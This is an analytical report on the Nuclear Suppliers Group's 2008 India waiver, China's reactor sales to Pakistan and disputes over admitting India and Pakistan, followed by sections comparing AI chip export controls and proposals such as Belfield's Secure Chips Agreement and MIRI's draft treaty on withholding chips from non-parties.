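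It is even harder to say whether refusing the waiver would have limited India's arsenal. The arsenal's growth since 2006 is small enough that India could have achieved it under the old restrictions. The waiver may matter more in future, if India decides that it needs a much larger arsenal. It would have the power reactors that are closed to inspectors, a working breeder reactor and enough domestic uranium to use them without shutting down its civilian plants.

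### What Washington got

The main American aim was a strategic partnership. In an article for the Arms Control Association, Mian and Ramana describe the deal as part of fifty years of American efforts to bring India into US strategy in Asia. Jaffer goes further and argues that civilian trade was a cover for strengthening India against China. "Cover" is too strong, because India did need the fuel, but the commercial results suggest that the partnership was worth more to Washington than the trade.

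Military ties did grow. India had bought very few American weapons before 2008, and by 2020 the total value of agreed sales had passed $20 billion. Between 2016 and 2020 the two countries signed agreements on military logistics, secure communications and the sharing of map and satellite data. India also joined regular talks and naval exercises with the United States, Japan and Australia, and the four countries are known as the Quad.

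However, India remained an independent partner. It agreed in 2018 to buy an advanced Russian air defence system despite the threat of American sanctions, and it bought far more Russian oil after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In August 2025 the United States raised tariffs on many Indian goods to 50 per cent, half of which was a penalty for buying Russian oil. India did stop buying Iranian oil in 2019, but only when Washington threatened sanctions on buyers, so little of that change can be credited to the nuclear deal.

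The deal's contribution to military cooperation is also uncertain. China's growing power gave India a separate reason to move closer to the United States, particularly after a border clash in 2020 killed 20 Indian soldiers. But the nuclear restrictions had long been a grievance in Delhi, and it is hard to imagine the two armed forces sharing so much while the United States was still leading an effort to deny India nuclear fuel. Removing the restrictions probably made the partnership easier to build, but it gave Washington little control over how India used the partnership.

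## Pakistan, Israel and the dispute over membership

By late 2026 the Nuclear Suppliers Group had exempted only India from the full-scope condition, although Pakistan and Israel had both wanted similar access to nuclear trade. Pakistan has nevertheless started up four Chinese power reactors beyond the two that China declared when it joined the Group in 2004, and a fifth is under construction. China says that its sales do not need an exemption, so it never asked the Group to grant Pakistan one.

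### What China told the Group in 2004

In the mid-1990s the United States began urging China to join either the Zangger Committee or the Nuclear Suppliers Group. China chose the Zangger Committee, whose members may sell to a state without full-scope safeguards. John Wolf, then the US Assistant Secretary of State for non-proliferation, told Congress that China had an "obvious reason" for this choice, since it was supplying Pakistan with a power reactor at Chashma, in Punjab (House Committee on International Relations, *Should China Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?*, 2004). Chinese officials later asked how the Nuclear Suppliers Group treated existing contracts, and China applied to join in January 2004.

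The existing-contracts exception lets a country that joins the Group later complete its earlier deals, so China could still build a second reactor at Chashma. Tom Lantos, the committee's senior Democrat, warned that China might describe future sales as "follow on contracts". He wanted a written and exclusive list of what the Pakistani contract covered before the Group admitted China. Wolf said that Russia might have been difficult in the Group because it was protecting its sales to India and Iran, but he did not expect the same from China.

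China told the Group what it still meant to supply to Pakistan. Horner, in *China, Pakistan Set Reactor Deal*, quotes an American official who said in 2010 that China had declared only the Chashma 1 and 2 reactors. Hibbs (2011), in *Moving Forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG*, reports that China went further, according to people who were present in 2004. They said China told the Group it had no intention of selling Pakistan any more power reactors and listed the goods it would still export under the old agreement. Both accounts rely on unnamed people who spoke after the dispute had begun, but they agree that China declared only two reactors.

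### Five more reactors

In March 2010 Mark Hibbs, a nuclear analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, visited an industry exhibition in Beijing, where a Chinese state company's panel listed two new reactors at Chashma among its construction projects. Until then, the only evidence of the reactors had been rumours and unconfirmed statements from officials in Islamabad.

At the Group's annual meeting that June, several members asked China about the reactors. Chinese officials replied vaguely that all their exports would follow the Guidelines. The American official quoted by Horner said any reactor beyond the two declared in 2004 would need an exception approved by consensus in the Group. The United States and European governments raised the matter again at the June 2011 meeting, according to Dawn, but China went ahead with Chashma 3 and 4.

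China argues that the existing-contracts exception covers these sales, though versions of the argument differ. World Politics Review's *China and Pakistan Renew Atomic Friendship* says both governments presented Chashma 3 and 4 as a continuation of a 1985 cooperation accord. Deccan Chronicle's *Supply of nuclear reactors to Pakistan under NSG norms* instead reports a Chinese claim that the sales rest on a contract negotiated in 2003, the year before China joined the NSG.

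Either version is possible, because the exception covers agreements as well as contracts and has no time limit. If China had promised Pakistan six reactors in 1985 or 2003, it could probably have built all six. But it is hard to see why China would then have declared only two when it joined the group. Russia had an older agreement with India and accepted that the agreement covered only the two reactors it named.

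The argument is even weaker for Karachi, where China later built two much larger reactors. Karachi is on the coast, far from Chashma, so these were not additions to an existing station. They were also the first exports of the Hualong One, a Chinese design that did not exist in 2003. A third Hualong One, Chashma 5, is under construction. World Nuclear News' *Dome installed at Pakistan's Chashma unit 5* (2026) reports that the two countries signed a $4.8 billion deal for it in June 2023, nineteen years after China joined the Group. Workers poured the first concrete in December 2024 and installed the inner dome in November 2026, and Pakistan expects the reactor to start producing electricity in September 2030.

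The US State Department kept objecting. An official quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *China, Pakistan Reach Nuke Agreement* said that members had discussed the sales at several annual meetings, and that new reactors at Chashma appeared to go beyond what the Group had accepted in 2004. But China faced no visible consequences within the Group, where it remains a member and could veto any joint response.

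Pakistan's six operating reactors produce about 17 per cent of its electricity, while India's produce about 3 per cent. China had not declared four of Pakistan's six in 2004. As of August 2026, India had no working foreign reactor that depended on its exemption. For reactors at least, a willing supplier mattered more than the Group's permission.

### Did the waiver cause the sales?

The timing suggests that the India waiver influenced China's reactor sales to Pakistan. If the accounts of what China said in 2004 are right, it had ruled out selling Pakistan any further reactors. The Group exempted India in 2008, and within two years China was preparing to sell Pakistan two more. China had also told the Group in 2008 that it favoured an exemption based on "non-discrimination". Hibbs calls the American deal with India a "game changer" for China and Pakistan. The waiver also put those who objected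 to China's sale in an awkward position, because the United States, Russia and France were by then preparing to sell reactors to India. In 2010 the other 45 members could not agree on a common response.

However, China had wanted to supply Pakistan long before the waiver. In 1997 it joined the Zangger Committee instead of the Group so that it could keep supplying Pakistan, and it asked about the exception before applying to the Group in 2004. Kan writes in *China's Nuclear Technology Sales To Pakistan* that American officials considered sanctions in 1996 over Chinese technology transfers to Pakistan's nuclear programme. Lantos warned about follow-on contracts fourteen months before Bush and Singh announced their deal. China's legal argument does not depend on the waiver, so China could have made it even if the Group had refused India.

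Before 2008, Russia wanted to sell India more reactors at Kudankulam but waited for the Group to change its rules. After 2008, China was in a similar position with Pakistan and did not wait. This contrast is probably the best evidence that the waiver mattered, but it is limited. China may simply have cared less than Russia about the other members' objections. Russia had also sent fuel to Tarapur in 2001 even though nearly every member objected, so a united protest might not have stopped China either.

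China would probably have looked for a way to keep supplying Pakistan even without the India waiver. The waiver made this easier to do openly, and perhaps on a larger scale, because the governments most able to object had just made an exception for their own partner.

Pakistan also gave less than India. It accepted IAEA safeguards on the new reactors, including Chashma 3 and 4 (World Politics Review, *Understanding U.S. Policy on China-Pakistan Nuclear Deal*), but it did not have to open any existing plant to inspection. In June 2011, Hibbs and two Carnegie colleagues proposed that the Group set criteria by which Pakistan and other states without full-scope safeguards could qualify for trade. Hibbs warned that otherwise China and Pakistan would proceed without conditions, and they largely did.

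### Israel's dozen criteria

Israel had proposed something similar before the waiver, in a March 2007 paper to the Group that listed a dozen criteria for nuclear trade with states outside the NPT. An Israeli official quoted by Ynetnews said Israel wanted rule changes that would help such states buy less sensitive technology, and denied that it had sought a waiver. General rule changes suited Israel better than an exemption by name, which would have drawn attention to an arsenal it has never acknowledged and angered its neighbours.

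In the Arms Control Association's *Israel States Strong Interest in Nuclear Energy*, an Israeli source called the United States "myopic" for seeking an exemption that only India could use. The source argued that general criteria would give Israel and Pakistan a reason to accept more safeguards and stricter export controls, because doing so would qualify them for more trade. The source also thought it sensible to leave open the possibility of trade with Pakistan so as not to alienate it.

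The proposed criteria may have been less open than that, since a press report carried by Rediff said that only India and Israel would qualify. Even India's eligibility was unclear, because one criterion required full compliance with earlier nuclear cooperation agreements. The Arms Control Association's *Israel's Nuclear Trade Proposal in the Context of the U.S.-Indian Nuclear Deal* (2007) argued that India failed to meet it because of its 1974 explosion, which India still called peaceful. General criteria would therefore not have ended the argument over India, since somebody would still have had to decide whether India met them.

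The Arms Control Association also pointed out that Israel's list did not require a state to join the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions, or to stop producing material for weapons. Israel, India and Pakistan would all have found it difficult to stop production.

Pakistan wanted the same trading rights as India and later argued for general criteria too. The News' *Balancing non-proliferation and commercial interest*, a Pakistani article from 2016, argues, fairly, that conditions written with one state in mind are not really criteria. It then claims that Pakistan has a better record than India, partly because Pakistan scored higher on an index of nuclear security. Such an index measures how well a country guards its nuclear material. But other governments were more worried that the network of A. Q. Khan, whom the article does not mention, had sold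 Pakistani technology abroad.

### Who can join the Group

Membership is separate from permission to buy. India can import fuel and reactors without being a member, and joining would not exempt Pakistan from the full-scope condition. Members help make the rules, and each can block a change.

When a state applies, the Group considers five factors:

- whether it can supply the goods on the Group's lists
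- whether it follows the Guidelines
- whether it enforces export controls through its own laws
- whether it supports wider efforts against the spread of weapons of mass destruction
- whether it belongs to, and complies with, the NPT, a regional treaty banning nuclear weapons, or "an equivalent international nuclear non-proliferation agreement"

The treaty factor is the obstacle for India and Pakistan. *India's Quest for Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG)* (Parekh, 2026) argues that applicants don't have to meet all five factors, so the members could admit India if they all agreed. China disagrees, and called NPT membership "a mandatory standard" in a statement quoted in *India and the NSG Membership* (Balachandran, 2016).

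The Group's history does not support China on this. France helped found the Group while outside the NPT, and Argentina and Brazil joined the Group before they joined the treaty. But these are weak precedents for India, because the full-scope condition does not apply to France, which the NPT counts as a nuclear-weapon state, and Argentina and Brazil already met it when they joined the Group. India would be the first member since 1992 to need a special exemption to buy reactors from the others.

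### Two applications and no decision

The United States endorsed Indian membership in November 2010, and the Group discussed its relationship with India at every annual meeting from 2011. But India did not apply until 10 May 2016. One reason was that an applicant must first send the IAEA a letter accepting the Guidelines and ask the agency to publish it. According to Balachandran, India's letter of September 2008 had not asked for publication, so India sent a new one the day before it applied. Pakistan sent its own letter on 18 May and applied the next day.

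The Group met in Seoul on 23 and 24 June. Rafael Grossi, the outgoing Argentine chair who later became head of the IAEA, said afterwards that he had arrived thinking a decision was possible. But the applications were not on the agenda, reportedly because of Chinese pressure on the incoming South Korean chair. The members spent three hours on the general question of how states outside the NPT might take part, and agreed only to keep discussing it.

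Balachandran divides the members at Seoul into three camps. A large majority wanted to admit India. A handful were broadly sympathetic but wanted common criteria for all states outside the NPT before considering any one of them. The third camp was China, which insisted on NPT membership. Parekh names Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands and Switzerland as India's other main source of difficulty. All four were among the six critics of the 2008 waiver.

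India's foreign ministry complained of procedural hurdles raised by "one country". It also argued that early admission would have helped India meet its climate commitments, according to World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership* (2016). The climate argument was not very strong, because India could already buy reactors from any willing member. A Chinese spokesperson replied that China's position applied to every state outside the NPT and did not target India.

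By September China had softened its insistence on the treaty slightly and supported a two-step process. Members would first agree on a "non-discriminatory formula" for all states outside the NPT and then consider individual applications. China could veto both the formula and the applications, so this seemingly more flexible position gave it a second chance to block India.

The members met again in Vienna in November. Several suggested requiring applicants to sign the CTBT, according to Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Suppliers Discuss Membership* (2016). Every existing member had signed it, while India and Pakistan had not.

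### The Grossi draft

On 6 December 2016, Grossi circulated a draft note listing nine commitments that the Group would ask each applicant to confirm. The Arms Control Association's *NSG Membership Proposal Would Undermine Nonproliferation* published the text and argued that India would have to do nothing beyond what it had promised in 2008. The table compares the nine commitments with India's existing ones.

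| Commitment in the draft | Was it new for India? |
|---|---|
| Separate current and future civilian plants from the rest | No |
| Declare all current and future civilian plants to the IAEA | No |
| Accept safeguards on declared plants, and on future civilian plants that the IAEA and the applicant consider eligible | Slightly, since India had kept this decision entirely to itself |
| Have an Additional Protocol that covers the civilian plants | Arguably, since India's protocol requires reporting only on exports |
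| Keep imported items, and anything made from them, out of uninspected plants | No |
| Conduct no nuclear tests | Yes, since India had offered only a voluntary moratorium |
| Describe its plans for supporting the CTBT | Mostly, though a description is much less than a signature |
| Support disarmament and peaceful nuclear energy | No |
| Join a consensus of the other members on any other applicant from outside the NPT | Yes |

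The Arms Control Association was right that most of the list was undemanding, but it overlooked the commitment on nuclear testing. India had refused to make such a promise in 2008, and The Wire expected the clause to cause difficulty in Delhi.

If a member conducted a nuclear test, the draft provided for consultations that could lead to suspension of trade and even loss of membership, but neither penalty was automatic. The member could also try to block its own punishment, unless the others had agreed in advance to decide without it. India's 2016 agreement with Japan was much stricter, because a side note provided for cooperation to stop if India tested.

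Pakistan had a different objection, which was that it would have to meet the same membership conditions as India but would still be unable to buy from other members, because the 2008 exemption covers only India. A critic from the Pakistani side complained in South Asian Voices that the proposal weakened non-proliferation standards and favoured India.

Some Indians were also wary of new membership criteria. Balachandran quotes a former foreign secretary who had worked on the 2008 exemption and feared that the criteria might reopen its terms. If that looked likely, he thought India should keep the exemption and stop pressing for membership. Balachandran would accept some new criteria, but not a halt to the production of weapons material, a requirement to classify every reactor on the public grid as civilian, or any practice that existing members did not all follow. These limits would have left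 the Group little of importance to ask of India. The members never adopted Grossi's draft.

### What India would gain from a seat

The waiver already lets suppliers sell reactors and enriched uranium to India, though Parekh lists better access to both among the benefits of membership. Membership by itself would not entitle India to enrichment technology, because the 2011 rule requires a buyer to be an NPT party.

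The main thing India would gain from membership is a veto over the rules. If it had been a member in 2011, it could have stopped the Group from adopting the enrichment and reprocessing rule. As a member, it could also block any future attempt to narrow its exemption, which it now has to rely on a friendly member to do.

India could also keep Pakistan out. Grossi's ninth commitment was meant to prevent this by having each new member promise not to be the only one opposing another applicant from outside the NPT. But the promise would not have bound India if even one other government opposed Pakistan. It also covered only membership, so India could still have vetoed an exemption allowing the other members to sell to Pakistan.

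The order of admission matters because whichever of India and Pakistan joined first could block the other, perhaps indefinitely. This gives China a practical reason, apart from any principle about the NPT, to insist that both be treated alike. It also gives India a reason to seek a decision on its own application before the Group considers Pakistan's.

### The position in late 2026

Ten years after the applications, the Group still has 48 members, and neither India nor Pakistan is among them. Balachandran had predicted that the Group would look favourably on India's application at its next annual meeting, in 2017. He also thought China was unlikely to keep insisting on NPT membership if the other 47 members agreed on criteria that didn't require it. The other members never agreed on such criteria, so the second prediction was never tested.

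Foreign governments continue to express support for India. The United States did so again in a 2023 joint statement, according to The Loop's *Rebuilding nuclear credibility through fair energy access*. Slovakia reaffirmed its "constructive approach" to Indian membership during a visit by Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi in June 2026, according to The Tribune's *Slovakia reaffirms "constructive approach" for India's Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*. Such statements are easy to make and change little, because most members already supported India in 2016. EurAsian Times' *China's "Nuclear Veto" Remains India's Greatest NSG Obstacle*, published in February 2026, questioned whether India's new nuclear law would be enough to get it into the Group.

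The Group has said little publicly about the applications in recent years. Its statement after the Seoul meeting had promised further discussion of states outside the NPT. *Chair's Statement, Plenary Meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), from the July 2025 meeting in Cape Town and published by South Africa's Department of International Relations and Cooperation, does not mention India, Pakistan or the admission of such states. In May 2026 Tropepi told the NPT review conference about the Group's work since 2022, including changes to its control lists, a review of enrichment technology and a seminar for African governments, but did not mention the applications. The members may still be discussing them in private, but they evidently have no progress that all 48 want to announce.

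### Exemption by name or by criteria

Exempting a state by name limits the damage to the rule, and in 2008 it spared the members an argument about India's merits that they might never have settled. But other states could not earn the same exemption by improving their conduct, and China could reasonably ask why only an American partner should benefit. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, argued for a general approach in *NSG Membership* (Goldschmidt, 2011), which contends that the Indian exemption undermined the credibility of the non-proliferation regime.

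Criteria could have given Pakistan and Israel a reason to open more plants to inspection or sign the CTBT, but they would also have carried a larger risk. Any state that met them would have had a strong claim to nuclear trade, even if it kept its weapons, and NPT members might have wondered what they had gained by giving theirs up. It is also easy to write criteria that favour a particular country. Israel's criteria would reportedly have admitted Israel and excluded Pakistan, while the Pakistani article preferred measures on which Pakistan scored well.

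The Group has never adopted criteria for trade or membership, so there is no direct evidence that criteria would have worked better. But the members had their best chance to set demanding ones before September 2008, while India still needed their permission to import fuel. By 2016 India could buy uranium and reactors, and Pakistan was getting its reactors from China. Membership was the main thing the Group could still offer them, and neither country needed it enough to accept limits on its weapons programme.

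## AI chip controls and proposals to withhold chips from states outside a treaty

As of early December 2026, no treaty limits dangerous AI work, and no group of governments has agreed to sell AI chips only to buyers that accept inspection. The United States has its own export rules, which it changed several times in 2025 and 2026, and leads a loose coalition of governments that want to protect the supply chain. Some of its allies have related controls. Denying chips to states outside a treaty is still a proposal, though two published versions set out detailed terms.

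### Who makes the chips

The American company Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and Google and Amazon design some of their own. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the chips' high-speed memory. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to print the finest circuits. Japanese companies supply much of the silicon, chemicals and other equipment.

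Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, finds in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that many steps of the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. This comparison somewhat overstates how much more concentrated chip-making is, because it sets the narrowest steps in chip-making against goods such as valves and pumps, while far fewer companies can export a whole reactor. Belfield concludes that an agreement to restrict advanced chips would need the active support of only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

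China is missing from that list. In September 2024, Belfield thought a self-sufficient Chinese supply chain was "years if not decades away". Chinese companies do make AI chips, and the best known are Huawei's Ascend series. China cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, so its manufacturers must use older ones, which makes advanced chips slower and more expensive to produce. Huawei partly makes up for weaker chips by wiring more of them together, with 384 in its CloudMatrix 384 system.

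By late 2026 these chips still seemed to be only a partial substitute for American ones. Chinese companies were renting so many Nvidia chips in other countries that the US government wrote a 132-page rule against it. US officials also suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia came to $12 billion and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Companies with enough good chips at home would have less reason to look abroad. This evidence is indirect, since some of them may simply prefer Nvidia's software, which most AI developers already know. But a country that is short of chips is unlikely to have many to sell to others.

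### Rules that Washington made and dropped

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, announced a licence requirement for advanced AI chips going to any country. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies faced few limits. China and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect to be refused licences. Every other country, including India, Israel and the Gulf states, was limited to computing power equal to roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027.

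A government in the middle tier could double its ceiling by signing a security agreement with Washington, and companies that met American security standards could buy more. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, says the aim was to supply advanced chips to buyers and destinations that would accept safety and security measures. This was the closest the United States has come to a worldwide condition of supply for chips, although it set the condition alone.

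Biden's officials had reportedly consulted the incoming Trump administration on the rule, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). Most of the rule was due to take effect on 15 May 2025, but the new administration announced that month that it would not enforce the rule. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that the industry and American allies and partners had protested. Many of those partners were in the middle tier.

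The administration then made separate deals with individual buyers. When President Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and Nvidia agreed to supply Humain, a Saudi state-backed company. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed Humain and the Emirati company G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each. The buyers had to meet security and reporting requirements, and both governments had promised large investments in the United States. Each country negotiated its own terms, whereas the January rule would have applied the same ceiling, and the same published ways of raising it, to both.

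Policy on China changed even faster. In April 2025 the administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier American limits. It reversed that decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from these sales. In December Trump said that China could also buy the much more powerful H200, with the government taking 25 per cent.

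BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into the regulations in January. Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse a licence for such chips, but they would now consider each application on its merits if the chip was already on sale in the United States. A company could ship China no more than half the volume it sold at home, and it had to check its customers. These conditions protected American buyers' supply and made some misuse less likely, but they did not require China to accept any limit on its AI work.

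On 30 September 2025, BIS published another rule, which placed new controls on companies owned by firms on its blacklists. Less than six weeks later, as part of a trade truce with China, it suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

Dropping the country tiers also left exporters unsure which older requirements still applied, because the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced, had absorbed some of them. One requirement, dating from November 2023, was a licence for sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world. On 31 May 2026, a year after the tiers were dropped, BIS (2026) told exporters that this requirement still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the guidance resolved an ambiguity left by the rule's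 withdrawal.

In March 2026 news organisations reported a draft rule that would have brought back licensing for nearly every country. Small orders would have received a light review, while governments that wanted very large numbers of chips might have had to give security assurances and invest in American AI. The administration did not adopt the draft, and issued a much narrower rule in November.

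### The rule of November 2026

The new rule took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it, which is unusual. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told the technology site The Next Web that BIS itself had written every earlier BIS rule the fellow had seen.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" to other places. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list. Companies with headquarters in the United States, and their subsidiaries, are exempt if the seller meets reporting requirements. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan,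 2026). An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian competitor needs one.

The rule also restores licence requirements for several older groups of countries, including China and the Gulf states. India is not in those groups and is not one of the five. It faced a national ceiling in January 2025 and now needs no licence for ordinary purchases. It did not have to accept any inspection of its AI work to gain this access.

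The other main change concerns rented chips. BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So a Chinese company that could not buy an Nvidia chip could rent one in Singapore or Malaysia.

Sellers now need a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a "significant" amount of compute to companies based in China or another embargoed country. The same applies if a data centre takes on such customers after receiving its chips. The exemption for American companies covers only the licence for the five countries, so it does not let an American data centre in Malaysia serve Chinese customers freely. Data centres that already had such customers have ninety days, until mid-February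 2027, to get a licence. The rule does not apply to the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. One H100 scores 15,840, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The limit applies to one data centre or to several networked to work as one. A Chinese company could probably still rent just under that amount from each of several unconnected sites, but training a single large model that way would be much harder.

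BIS will consider applications case by case and will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. Possible penalties include import restrictions and tougher licensing for the whole country. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, eighteen months after the government said it would not enforce it. The interim rule is open for public comment until 19 January 2027, so the terms could change again.

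### Pax Silica

The United States launched a coalition called Pax Silica in December 2025 to make the AI supply chain more secure, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia signed its declaration at the start. India joined later, on 20 February 2026, during an AI summit in New Delhi.

Pax Silica's members promise to cooperate on investment and to reduce their dependence on unreliable suppliers, by which they largely mean China. Their declaration is not binding and sets no common condition for selling chips. Joining does not guarantee access to chips either. Singapore was a founding member, and eleven months later the United States put it on the list of countries where diversion was a particular risk. A chip suppliers' group could perhaps grow out of Pax Silica, since several of the necessary governments already meet there,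 but so far its members have agreed to secure their own supply without deciding whom to refuse.

### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield proposes turning the American controls into a condition that any state could meet. An International AI Agency would write safety standards for the most powerful AI systems, check that governments followed them, and help countries share the benefits of AI. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, suppliers would refuse to export large quantities of state-of-the-art chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. A state that later complied could start buying again.

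To qualify, a government would have to regulate the companies developing AI on its territory. Belfield suggests that companies should tell the government before they begin a very large training run, assess the risks, protect their models from theft, report on big data centres and let outsiders test the results. This condition covers all of a state's most advanced AI work, including work on chips it made or already owned, but leaves out nearly all other computing. Belfield and colleagues earlier estimated that state-of-the-art AI chips were less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

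The agreement would develop in four phases:

1. Suppliers give each chip a unique identity and record its owner in a registry. Reports from six companies would be enough to start one: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. Sellers document each chip's movements, and auditors make random checks that chips are where the records place them.
3. New chips carry hardware features that could confirm their location, limit how many of them work together, or let someone disable them remotely.
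4. Suppliers withhold chips from states that do not take part in the agency.

The refusal to sell comes last, after suppliers have learned to track chips. That order makes sense because suppliers cannot enforce a ban without knowing where the chips have gone. But for years the agreement would only improve tracking, and suppliers could stop before ever refusing a sale.

Belfield expects the suppliers to join partly because they would fear badly supervised AI in other countries, and partly because a "compute haven" with weak rules could undercut their own companies. Buyers would join to keep their access to new chips. He argues that control over this access gives suppliers lasting influence because chips are hard to stockpile. Each generation goes out of date within a few years or even months, so a company that cannot buy new ones falls behind.

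This is true of competition at the frontier, but less so of danger, because old chips still work. If better methods let developers build a given system with less computing power, a state could eventually reach dangerous capabilities with the chips it already had. The proposal assumes that progress depends mainly on ever larger amounts of compute, and Belfield writes that it would be much less attractive if developers found far more efficient methods or learned to spread training across many sites.

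Belfield also answers the objections that refusing to sell gives buyers a reason to smuggle chips, do more with fewer of them, or make their own. He replies that American controls already create these incentives, that most assessments found little smuggling, and that China was far from making its own advanced chips. The first reply still holds, but the other two are dated. The US government now sees enough risk of diversion to require licences for five more countries, and China is making AI chips in quantity, though not as many as it wants.

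Another objection is that the agreement would divide the world into states that may have a powerful technology and states that may not, as the NPT did. Belfield accepts that critics will raise this, and that big importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent any limits. He argues, in reply to all critics of the plan, that American controls already affect the whole market and will probably continue. That is a fair argument for replacing them with a rule that other states can satisfy, but it does not show that the states concerned would accept the rule. The Gulf states have since got chips through bilateral deals without any such agency.

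The agreement might also antagonise China. Belfield expects the agency to begin with American allies and without China, because of US-China rivalry, Chinese anger over export controls, and Western fear of espionage. He responds that existing controls cut China off from advanced chips completely, while the agreement would offer it a way to regain access. This answer was good in 2024 but is weaker now, because in January 2026 the United States agreed to consider selling China the H200 without the agreement's safeguards. China would therefore have to accept inspections under Belfield's agreement to get chips that it may be able to buy without them.

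### A draft treaty that denies chips to outsiders

The other proposal, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is much stricter. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, and accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued that artificial superintelligence would probably kill everyone. The draft shows how governments might prevent anyone from building superintelligence, which it defines as AI so capable that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The drafters say that they are not experts in international law and that their numbers are best guesses.

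Every party to the draft treaty would promise not to build superintelligence, so no class of states would be allowed to build it. A new International Superintelligence Agency would enforce limits on the number of arithmetic operations used in training, the process by which developers adjust a model using large amounts of computation. The last column of the table shows how long 16 H100 chips would need at full speed, which real training runs do not reach.

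| Training run | What a party must do | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10²² operations | Nothing | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Report it in advance; the agency may monitor or pause it | A week to two years |
| Over 10²⁴ operations | Prohibit it | Over two years |
| Further training of an existing model, over 10²³ operations | Prohibit it | Over ten weeks |

Belfield uses a figure of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. This is twenty times the limit. The agency's council could allow exceptions by a two-thirds vote, for example for medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

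The draft sets its hardware limit at 16 H100s. Any larger group of AI chips would have to be in a declared facility where the agency could monitor it, and parties would have 120 days to find these chips and move them there. The hardware and training limits fit together fairly well, because someone who stayed within the hardware limit would need at least two years to complete a prohibited training run from scratch. Further training of an existing model is harder to catch this way because it could take as little as ten weeks.

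The American rule of November 2026 starts at a level 47 times higher than the draft treaty's limit. A data centre just below the American threshold could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations for a Chinese customer in about fifteen days at full speed. The American rule is meant to stop certain customers from training the most advanced models, while the draft treaty is meant to stop everyone from doing so.

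### What non-parties would lose

Under the draft, parties could normally buy AI chips from one another, with the agency tracking every sale. Sales of chip-making equipment between parties would carry no presumption of approval and would depend on the risk that the buyer might divert the equipment or leave the treaty. Sales of chips or equipment to a non-party would face a "presumption of denial".

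The restrictions on non-parties extend well beyond AI. Parties could not sell them chips made with 28-nanometre technology or better, or the equipment to make such chips, unless the agency authorised and tracked the sale. Manufacturers have used that technology since about 2011, and such chips are in phones, cars and household electronics. Most countries would therefore have a strong incentive to join. A state that stayed out would also have a strong incentive to build its own chip industry, which sales for non-AI uses would help pay for.

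The draft does not explain how a non-party could overcome the presumption of denial. The agency would presumably decide, and its fifteen-member council takes most decisions by majority. Five seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, which include the United States and China, so the drafters evidently expect both countries to join. This expectation is the biggest practical difference from Belfield's plan. If China joined, inspectors would monitor its chip factories, and countries outside the treaty could not buy chips from them. If China stayed out, the parties would be trying to deny chips to a country that already makes them.

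The article on sales does not mention renting chips. A company from a non-party state might be able to rent compute in a party's data centre but could not use it for prohibited training, because parties must prevent such training by anyone in their territory and inspectors would monitor how the chips were used.

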